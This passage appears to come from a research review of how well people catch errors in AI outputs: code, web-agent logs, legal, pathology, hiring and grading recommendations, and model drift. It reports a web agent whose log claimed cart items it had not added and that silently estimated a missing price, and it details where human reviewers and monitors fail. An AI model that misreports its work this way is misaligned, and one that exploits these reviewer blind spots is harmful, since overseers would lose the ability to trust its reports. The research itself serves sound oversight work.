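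*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a study of 917 students in an introductory programming course, also suggests that errors are easier to fix than to find. The researchers' software put small bugs into correct AI-generated code, and failing tests then alerted the students. The students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt after one of these bugs than after a failure caused by their own prompts. Unlike the participants who faced silent defects, these students knew that something was wrong.

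### Judging a short statement about the code

One proposal for making review easier is to have the AI system write assertions, which are lines of code that check a condition the result must meet and raise an error if it doesn't. The reviewer then reads a line or two instead of the whole program. This works only if the reviewer can tell whether an assertion is correct.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each judged ten assertions about short functions. The programmers rejected only 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.6, half that of volunteers with the least informative approval screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The two tasks are too different to compare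 directly, but the programmers were clearly not good at theirs.

For one function, which finds the elements two lists share, 92% recognised the correct assertion as correct, but only 10% recognised the wrong one as wrong. The wrong assertion looked plausible but failed if an element appeared twice in the first list.

Explanations in plain English did not help. Programmers who saw explanations that left out a condition imposed by the assertion were less accurate than those who saw exact explanations, and more confident than those who saw none (4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99).

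A follow-up study with ten other people, who spoke their thoughts aloud, suggests why errors that look right go unnoticed. When participants judged an assertion to be wrong, they had often worked through a counterexample, but in 14 of 18 such cases they used it to confirm a suspicion they already had. They were less likely to look for a counterexample if the assertion gave them no reason for suspicion.

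### Reading the log of a web agent

An agent that uses a web browser can leave a detailed log, with a description and a screenshot of each step. In principle, a reviewer can find any error by reading it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works in three studies of Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

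In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could intervene as the agent worked. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

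Participants found the logs long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For each design, participants judged two wrong answers and one right answer after the agent had finished. They correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. But each design was tested on different tasks, and the specification took the longest to review, so the design itself may not explain the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still make mistakes in individual steps.

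For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log and manually linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original log and four with the redesigned view. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported averages.

| | Original log | Redesigned view |
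|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Mean time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean time when they missed one | 252 s | 234 s |
| Mean confidence when they caught one (out of 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Mean confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesigned view did not help participants catch any more errors. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the original log.

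Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Effect of the redesigned view | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when participants caught an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
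| Confidence, all answers | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, when participants missed an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Only the last interval excludes zero, and only barely. The gain in speed is therefore uncertain, and a larger study might still find that the view improves accuracy. The best-supported effect of the view is that people who missed an error felt surer of their answer. A possible cause is the green tick that the researchers put beside a requirement whenever the agent's log recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. This could make an agent's mistake look like a passed check.

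### What confidence and time reveal about a review

A reviewer's confidence is almost useless for telling a good review from a bad one. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. Their average rating was only slightly higher for the defects they did fix. The programmers studied by Kaufman and colleagues were also about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

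People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more useful, but only for comparing ratings from the same person, not from different people. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

The time a reviewer spends is a better sign of whether they found an error than their confidence, but it isn't reliable. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. The longer time includes the repair, however, so some of the extra five minutes may have come after the reviewer found the fault. The programmers in the assertion experiment by Kaufman and colleagues had nothing to repair and still took longer to reject a wrong assertion than to accept one (123 seconds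 compared with 97). With Magentic-UI, successful and unsuccessful reviews took about the same time, perhaps because participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

Comparing review times across different tasks can lead to the wrong conclusion. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent the least time on the billing task and fixed the most defects there. If a reviewer finishes much faster than she usually does on similar work, her manager has reason to take a second look, but a long review may only mean the work was hard to follow.

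Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses and their heart and breathing measures with a watch. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, which may reflect more reading and thinking. Their eyes also rested on fewer separate points per minute. But that pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, so it isn't a general sign of careful review. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successful reviews from failures.

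*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to study how 32 practitioners read code. Humans had written all of the code, but participants looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, by up to 60% when it was more complex. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not measure whether participants found them, so the experiment does not show whether looking longer helped them find more faults.

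### From short tasks to experts and their own systems

Programming skill seems to help, though the evidence conflicts. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57% (8 of 14). Only seven participants called themselves advanced. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Kaufman and colleagues found no link between programming experience and accuracy, but their participants judged single lines of logic, while Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could run the code with their own inputs. Experience may help more with choosing a test that exposes a defect than with spotting a mistake in a formula.

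Experts also know things about their own systems that no participant could know. Someone who keeps a club's accounts would probably think of refunds at once. She also knows what she wants, while an experimenter has to assume it. Three Magentic-UI users noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day, but they wanted to handle this in different ways, such as using the average or only weekend prices. Higher stakes may also help, since one of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants admitted making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

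Other differences suggest that reviewers at work would do worse than the participants. Errors were unusually common, as in the two smaller approval experiments. The agent's first version was faulty in four of the six programming tasks, and half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong. Each programming task also involved only one function, while a real change may affect dozens of files. Checking takes effort even for skilled people. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased developers' workload at every level of experience, because they had to compare the AI's output with their own understanding.

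Small samples add to the uncertainty. Even for the same six silent defects, the true fix rate could plausibly be between about 28% and 51%. The Magentic-UI studies were even smaller, and their participants were employees of one company who already knew about agents.

The advantage of knowing one's own system may also shrink as agents write more of it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), novices who used a coding agent submitted code as accurate as experts' code but understood it less well. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI. A developer responsible for a system that an agent has largely written can know little more about how it works than an outside reviewer.

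## Experiments on checking AI decisions about cases and patients

Someone who reviews an AI's recommendation about a person usually has only the file and the recommendation, and may never learn whether her decision was right, whereas a programmer can run an agent's code and see what happens. Researchers have studied such reviewers in a simulated court and in pathology, hiring, lending and exam grading.

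### Default judgments with an AI assistant

Worledge and colleagues, who found the defects in judgments granted by the Los Angeles court, also built an AI assistant for reviewing these cases. It assesses each legal requirement separately, such as whether the company sued within the four-year limit. A language model copies relevant quotations and tables from the file, and software discards any it can't find in the original. The model then uses the rest to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The reviewer can open each quotation on its original page.

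The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. One group had the case files and a checklist of requirements, and the other also had the assistant. The analysis uses 204 case evaluations from each group, or 1,428 decisions per group on seven requirements. The counts and times in the table are calculated from the rates that Worledge and colleagues report.

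| | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Wrong decisions (of 1,428) | 167 | 106 | 91 |
| Wrong acceptances (of 89 failed requirements) | 22 | Not reported | 14 |
| Wrong rejections (of 1,339 satisfied requirements) | 145 | Not reported | 77 |
| Average time per requirement | 49 s | – | 37 s |

With the assistant, the students' catch rate rose from 75% to 84% and their false alarm rate fell from 11% to 6%. This means they got better at telling failed requirements from satisfied ones, rather than just more or less willing to object. The assistant also cut the average review from about 5.8 minutes to 4.3, close to the four minutes the court's own attorneys spend.

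Accuracy is a poor measure here too. The students with the assistant caught 75 of the 89 failures but made 91 wrong decisions in total, two more than someone who accepted every requirement unread would have made. A wrong acceptance can also do more harm than a wrong rejection, because a defendant can lose part of her wages, whereas the company may only have to file again.

The evidence that the assistant reduces wrong rejections is stronger than the evidence that it helps people catch defects. Students caught eight more defects with the assistant, but six of those involved a single requirement, that the company must not request more money than in its original complaint. Students caught 11 of 18 such failures alone and 17 with the assistant. On the requirement to prove the debtor's address, they caught 13 of 19 failures alone and 12 with the assistant. Of the 11 defects serious enough to prevent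 judgment, they caught 8 alone and 9 with the assistant.

It is also uncertain how much the students added to the assistant's performance. Students with the assistant made 15 fewer errors than the assistant alone, but Worledge and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. The students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some in cases that unaided students had answered correctly.

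### When an unfinished review counts as approval

When the ten minutes were up, the study's website saved the student's answers and marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. About 94% of the requirements were satisfied, so this automatic answer was right more often than the unaided students were. If the unfinished requirements were similar to the rest, running out of time could raise a student's accuracy score. It would also prevent wrong rejections of the unfinished requirements, but any defect among them would count as a wrong acceptance.

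The unaided students were slower, so the rule probably affected them more. In that case, some of the assistant's advantage in catching defects may come from helping students finish, and its advantage in avoiding wrong rejections may be larger than it looks. The size of both effects depends on how many requirements the students left unfinished.

If a court followed the same rule, defendants who are not there to object would have judgments entered against them because reviewers lacked time. Besanson's rule for agents, which denies an action if nobody reviews it in time, would be safer here, provided the company could ask again. A court could also leave the case undecided until someone had finished reading it.

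The students were new to this kind of case and used the assistant for only a few hours. Over months, a reviewer might learn where the assistant tends to fail, or might stop opening the quotations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court that could show which happens.

### Correct estimates that wrong advice overturned

Different students worked with and without the court assistant, so the experiment can't show what a particular student would have decided without a recommendation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had the same people do a task with and without recommendations. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience.

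The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Doctors need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was a working model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

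Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, 25% being the minimum for one common type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided judgments, a participant switched to the AI system's side of that line. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct first judgment in 38, or about 7% of the aided judgments. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misleads an expert who was right at first, because the 560 judgments include many in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong.

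The AI system may not have caused all 38 reversals. Experts often disagree about these percentages, and the same expert may give a different answer two weeks later. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how often experts change their answers anyway, but the experiment had no such group.

The AI system still improved the estimates overall. Without a time limit, participants were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with AI. A hospital that looked only at average error could overlook the patients for whom the AI's advice had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

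### How far advice moves an estimate

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information one has been shown, such as a suggested number. To measure it, Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate F as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate I and the AI system's estimate A:

F = β₀ + β₁I + β₂A.

The weights were 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI system's. Suppose an expert correctly puts a sample at 20% and the AI system puts it at 40%. Ignoring the constant β₀, the model predicts a final estimate of 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29%. This is less than halfway from the expert's estimate to the AI system's, but it is above the 25% threshold, so the laboratory may run a test on a sample that is too weak for it.

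Moving towards the advice can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and about equally good estimates is usually better than either one. But participants also moved towards the AI system's estimate when it was poor, though by less.

The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the influence of the advice. An expert who ignored the AI system would still have a positive weight, because her second estimate and the system's estimate would both tend to follow the true percentage. The direction of the effect is believable, but the experiment doesn't establish its exact size.

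Participants with more years of experience relied less on the advice. They were also more confident with AI than without it, and relied on it more in the judgments where they felt most confident. A pathologist's confidence in an AI-aided estimate may therefore partly reflect her having adopted the AI's answer.

### What a ten-second countdown changed

Participants judged half of the images in each round under a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases in each condition. The resulting errors averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread within each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

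There is better evidence that participants relied on the advice more when they were short of time. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

Earlier findings on time pressure conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people relied on automation more when time was short, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. Findings on anchoring also conflict. Time limits made people adjust less from an AI system's predictions of students' performance, but had no significant effect in a study of how consumers judge prices. The tasks differ considerably, and considering the advice may take time that a hurried person would rather spend on the problem.

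A countdown also differs from the time pressure in a hospital, where pathologists hurry because many cases are waiting. They can choose which slides to rush, and they may grow more tired as the day goes on.

### Discrimination in hiring and lending

In the court and pathology experiments, a reviewer could in principle have recognised each wrong recommendation by examining the case closely. Discrimination is harder to see because each choice between two applicants may look reasonable even when the choices together favour one group.

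Worledge and colleagues tested their assistant for bias by replacing defendants' names with names that suggest a different race or gender. Its accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. But even if an AI system's recommendations are fair, the final decisions may be unfair because reviewers can depart from them.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this problem with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 other people, the "applicants", add up numbers and play a game that involved repaying a loan. Each professional then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants and was paid according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

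One group of professionals had no AI advice. A second saw grades from a "fair" system, which did not use gender or nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" system, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants with AI advice which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

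Participants followed the fair system no more often than the generic one, and followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice.

The advice still changed the results for whole groups. Without AI, participants favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, and the generic system turned it into a preference for men. A small influence on each choice can have this effect because it pushes in the same direction over thousands of choices. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality, which participants also showed without AI.

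Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This fits the low rate of agreement. Some of the overruling occurred because participants partly followed their own preferences for men or women and for Germans or Italians. These preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI advice as without it. A manager who saw reviewers overrule the system so often might therefore give them too much credit for keeping its bias in check.

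In later interviews, 13 of the participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI system. The European Commission (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for reviewers who judge one pair at a time. It did not test oversight by someone who regularly compares the outcomes for men and women and can have the system changed.

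### Examiners who graded everything again

Reviewers can also disagree about what their job is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people with experience grading in computer science or psychology. An AI system had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its grading. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to oversee the system and identify possible errors.

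Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI system's. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer, and soon realised that they couldn't finish. One participant complained of still having to read and assess everything and then make the comparison. Another knew the task was oversight but said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

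Grading each answer before seeing the AI system's mark is a sound way to check it, because the mark can't influence the reviewer's judgment. But this takes at least as long as grading without AI, and when reviewers run out of time, the later answers go unchecked, even if those are the ones the system got wrong.

The groups proposed checking only some of the answers, such as unusual ones and those given no points or full points, where they expected the AI system to do worse. One group wanted to focus on students who had narrowly failed, because an error there would matter most. Participants also considered starting with the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which might keep a bored reviewer going but wouldn't lead her to the answers most likely to be wrong.

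Two groups designed a screen with no "accept" button for individual answers, so that reviewers would not feel obliged to judge each one. Another idea was to show how certain the AI system was about its marks. These proposals came from people who had just struggled with the task. The workshops explored how participants approached it and did not measure how many wrong marks each strategy would find. Checking the answers with extreme marks works only if the system makes more mistakes on them.

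Reviewers' feelings about the work may also affect how well they check. Some participants described feeling useless, bored or tired. One, who looked for answers that had been given too many points, felt bad about only taking points away. Another in the same group looked for students whom the system had wrongly failed, and had a better experience. Reviewers who dislike finding a certain kind of error may look for it less, even when it is as serious as other errors.

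### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong fairly often. The court assistant erred on about 7% of requirements, and the pathology system was substantially wrong on roughly half of the images. A reviewer with a more accurate system would see fewer errors, and research on visual search suggests that she would miss a larger share of them.

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that across many tasks, miss rates rise from around 10% to 30–40% or more when targets become rarer and nothing else changes.

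Trained professionals also show the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this experiment for a miss rate of up to 30% among radiologists.

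When targets are rare, people miss more of them, mainly because they need stronger evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion). Their ability to tell targets from other objects (sensitivity) stays about the same. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they also look at fewer objects before giving up and are quicker to answer that there is no target. They also raise fewer false alarms.

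A hypothetical reviewer checks 10,000 AI decisions. When half of the decisions are wrong, she catches 90% of the errors and objects to 10% of the correct decisions. The AI system then improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, and she catches only 60% of the errors. If her ability to tell right from wrong decisions hasn't changed, she now objects to about 1% of the correct decisions.

| | 50% of decisions wrong | 1% wrong, same evidence threshold | 1% wrong, higher evidence threshold |
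|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 4,500 | 90 | 60 |
| Errors missed | 500 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct decisions she objects to | 500 | 990 | about 100 |

The better AI system still leaves far fewer errors in total, so the prevalence effect is not a reason to prefer a worse one. But the reviewer contributes much less than before, because she now reads 10,000 files to catch 60 errors. Her higher threshold lets 30 more errors through but avoids almost 900 false objections, so it is not simply carelessness.

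The people in these experiments searched for objects or tumours, so applying the results to AI review assumes that searching for mistakes in a machine's recommendations is similar. The effect also varies. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect appeared only when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI decisions seldom get such feedback, which may partly protect them. But the feedback seems to work partly by teaching people that targets are rare, and a reviewer who is told that her system is 99% accurate may learn the same thing.

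### Judging first, marked evidence and more time

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI system's recommendation. The pathology participants did this, and many still moved towards the system's estimate in the second round. However, Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the rounds so that participants would not remember the images. Reviewers might be more likely to keep their own answer if it were still on the screen, but none of these experiments compared that arrangement with showing the recommendation from the start.

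Judging a case before seeing the assistant's advice also removes most of the time saved. The unaided law students took about 5.8 minutes per case, compared with 4.3 minutes for the aided group, and anyone who judged first would need at least as long as the unaided students. An organisation could limit the extra time by using the method on a random sample of cases, which would also show how often its reviewers and its AI system disagree when they decide independently.

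Marking the evidence saves time because the reviewer has less to search for. In the court experiment, it worked best when the answer was a fact found somewhere in many pages. For the date of the last payment, the amount of the debt and the debtor's address, the assistant reduced errors by 47% to 62% and review time by about a third. The savings were smaller or less certain for the chain of companies that had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning. Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut the time spent on legal complaints by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone brought no improvement.

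A quotation lets a reviewer check what the AI system found, but not what it overlooked on another page. The court experiment had no group that received recommendations without quotations, so the benefit may have come partly from the recommendations themselves. In the pathology experiment, the screen marked the cells that the AI system had detected, and participants still abandoned correct estimates. Linking an agent's claims to screenshots did not help the Magentic-UI users catch more wrong answers. Marked evidence seems most useful when the reviewer can answer the question by reading one passage, such as when checking a date. Counting hundreds of marked cells would take about as long as counting unmarked ones.

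Giving people more time had mixed results. Without the countdown, the pathology participants' unaided estimates were off by 13.6 points instead of 15.3, but wrong advice overturned just as many correct judgments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve detection of rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one, adding short periods with many targets and feedback, increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which delaying people's answers reduced the shift in their threshold. A forced pause helps only if the reviewer uses it to look at the case again, and someone who has already decided that nothing is wrong may just wait for it to end.

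## Whether reviewers notice when a model gets worse

In the court, pathology and hiring experiments, the AI system behaved the same way throughout, but a system in everyday use may drift. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that a cloud provider can change an application's behaviour by quietly updating the model behind it. The guide gives no figures on how often this happens. When it does, the reviewer may be the first person able to notice.

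### Sudden faults, gradual declines and moved errors

A sudden fault, such as a broken data feed that leaves fields blank, raises the error rate sharply. Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases and its reviewer, who handles 15 cases an hour, catches half of the errors. She normally finds an error every six or seven hours. If the error rate jumps to 40%, she finds about three an hour. If she raises the alarm whenever she finds two errors within an hour, she has an 83% chance of reporting the fault in its first hour, and about one normal hour in a hundred triggers a false alarm.

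A gradual decline is harder to spot. If the error rate rises from 2% to 5% over twelve weeks and she reviews 450 cases a week, she finds four or five errors in the first week and about eleven in the last. The count rises by only about 0.6 a week, far less than it varies by chance, so comparing each week with the week before won't reveal the decline. She has to compare each week with a fixed period before the decline began.

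An update can also move errors to new kinds of cases while average accuracy stays the same or rises. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases an update that raises accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

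This can do harm. Suppose the old version made five errors per 100 patients. All five were among younger patients, whose predictions the doctor checked, and she caught four of them. The new version makes two errors per 100, both among elderly patients, and she catches neither. The number of errors she misses rises from one to two, even though the system makes fewer. She also stops finding any mistakes, so the system looks perfect to her.

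### How many reviews it takes

Suppose instead that the error rate rises from 2% to 5% overnight and the reviewer still catches half of the errors. Visible errors then rise from 1 to 2.5 per 100 cases. The number of reviews needed to tell this increase from bad luck is approximately

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the old rate of visible errors (0.01) and p₁ the new one (0.025). A z_α of 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. A z_β of 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The answer is about 390 reviews. At four minutes each, they take 26 hours, or more than four days of six hours' reviewing.

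The formula uses the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, which is rough when errors are this rare. In 390 reviews, the reviewer would expect to see about four errors at the old rate and ten at the new one. If she raises the alarm at eight or more errors, an exact calculation gives her about a 76% chance of detecting the decline and slightly less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that she knows the old rate exactly and that she tests the total only once. If she tested it every evening, she would raise more false alarms.

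The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Reviews after the decline | Hours at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 390 | 26 |
| Reviewer catches every error | 190 | 13 |
| Old rate estimated from an equal number of earlier reviews | 940 | 63 |
| Reviewer also objects to 5% of correct decisions, and nobody checks which objections are right | 2,010 | 134 |

The last row is probably closest to many workplaces. The reviewer objects to 5.9% of cases before the decline and 7.25% after it, including false objections. Detecting that small difference takes five times as many reviews. An organisation can save most of that time by having someone confirm which objections were justified.

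All these figures assume that the reviewer catches the new errors as often as the old ones. An update that produces unfamiliar kinds of error could easily lower her catch rate. If it fell from one half to one fifth, she would count the same number of errors as before, and the count would not show that the model had got worse.

Her impression of a single day is even less useful. In 90 reviews, she finds an average of 0.9 errors before the decline and 2.25 after it. After the decline, she still finds one error or none on about a third of days.

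### Pooling reviewers' records

Ten reviewers who pool their records can collect 390 reviews in 2.6 hours. Each contributes only 39, and 37% of them will not have seen an error since the decline began. None could have detected the decline alone, and if a manager asked each of them whether anything seemed wrong, most would say no.

Pooling also reduces the harm done before anyone notices. If each of the ten reviewers waited until she had 390 reviews of her own, together they would handle 3,900 cases and miss about 98 errors. With a shared record, they would need only 390 reviews between them and would miss about 10.

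Pooled review records must cover the same version of the model, and the reviewers must agree on what counts as an error. Pooling can also hide a decline that affects only one kind of case, such as elderly patients, because the other cases dilute it. An organisation could track each kind separately, but it would then have fewer reviews of each. If it tracked 20 kinds and allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, it would get an average of one false alarm each time it tested them all.

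### Monitoring software that seems steady

A reviewer may also catch fewer errors because the system has seemed steady for a long time. The classic experiment on this is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to step in when the software missed a malfunction. The software's reliability stayed at a constant high or low level for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

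After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose software changed in reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed. This suggests that someone whose only job is review may stay more alert than a developer who answers approval prompts while trying to finish her own work.

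*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an early report on this research, gives more detail on a version with 24 people. In each ten-minute period, 16 malfunctions occurred. The software caught 14 of them at its more reliable level and 9 at its less reliable level. Participants knew that it was imperfect. Those whose software changed in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate stayed low among those whose software had constant reliability.

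Among participants whose software had constant reliability, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two or seven malfunctions in ten minutes. The rarity of failures therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although the groups were small and most reviewers of AI decisions see failures far less often than twice in ten minutes.

In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped working altogether, leaving participants to catch all 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block. Those who had seen constant reliability improved but still missed more malfunctions than the other group, even though the software's failure should have been obvious.

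### When an update breaks the user's picture of the errors

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of an update in a game designed so that nobody could be an expert at the task. Workers from an online marketplace decided whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI system named Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

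Marvin, the AI, was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, a worker had to use the results to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as all blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, it also introduced new errors.

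Workers did better after a model update that only removed errors. Workers whose update introduced new errors did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate model, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Their performance later stabilised.

A worker who keeps relying on the original error pattern after an update can lose most of her pay. Before the update, she accepts 80 of every 100 answers, all correct, and earns $3.20. In the extreme case where all 15 of the updated system's errors fall among the 80 answers she accepts, she gets 65 right and 15 wrong and earns only 20 cents. Once she learns the new pattern, she can earn $3.40.

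These workers learned the result of every choice immediately, and Marvin's errors followed a simple rule. A reviewer who gets little feedback would probably take longer to adapt. But she may be able to spot a new error by examining the case, whereas the workers could only look for a pattern in Marvin's mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining introduces new errors. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were better overall but were right in only 40% to 76% of the cases that the earlier ones had judged correctly. These figures can't be applied to updates of today's language models, because the models were small and such a large increase in training data is an extreme update.

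Developers can reduce the disruption by penalising errors during training that the old model didn't make. Bansal and colleagues found that this could often preserve more of the old model's correct answers with little loss of accuracy, although beyond a certain point they had to trade one for the other.

If an update changes a model's errors, users need to know where to look for them. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' difficulty in understanding what an update changed. The problem is worst for users who know the old version well and feel confident about when to rely on it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust after updates that reduced performance, and a finding by Pareek and colleagues that simply telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures.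 But a reviewer who trusts a system again isn't necessarily better at finding its errors, and a bare notice doesn't identify which cases she should check more carefully.

### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

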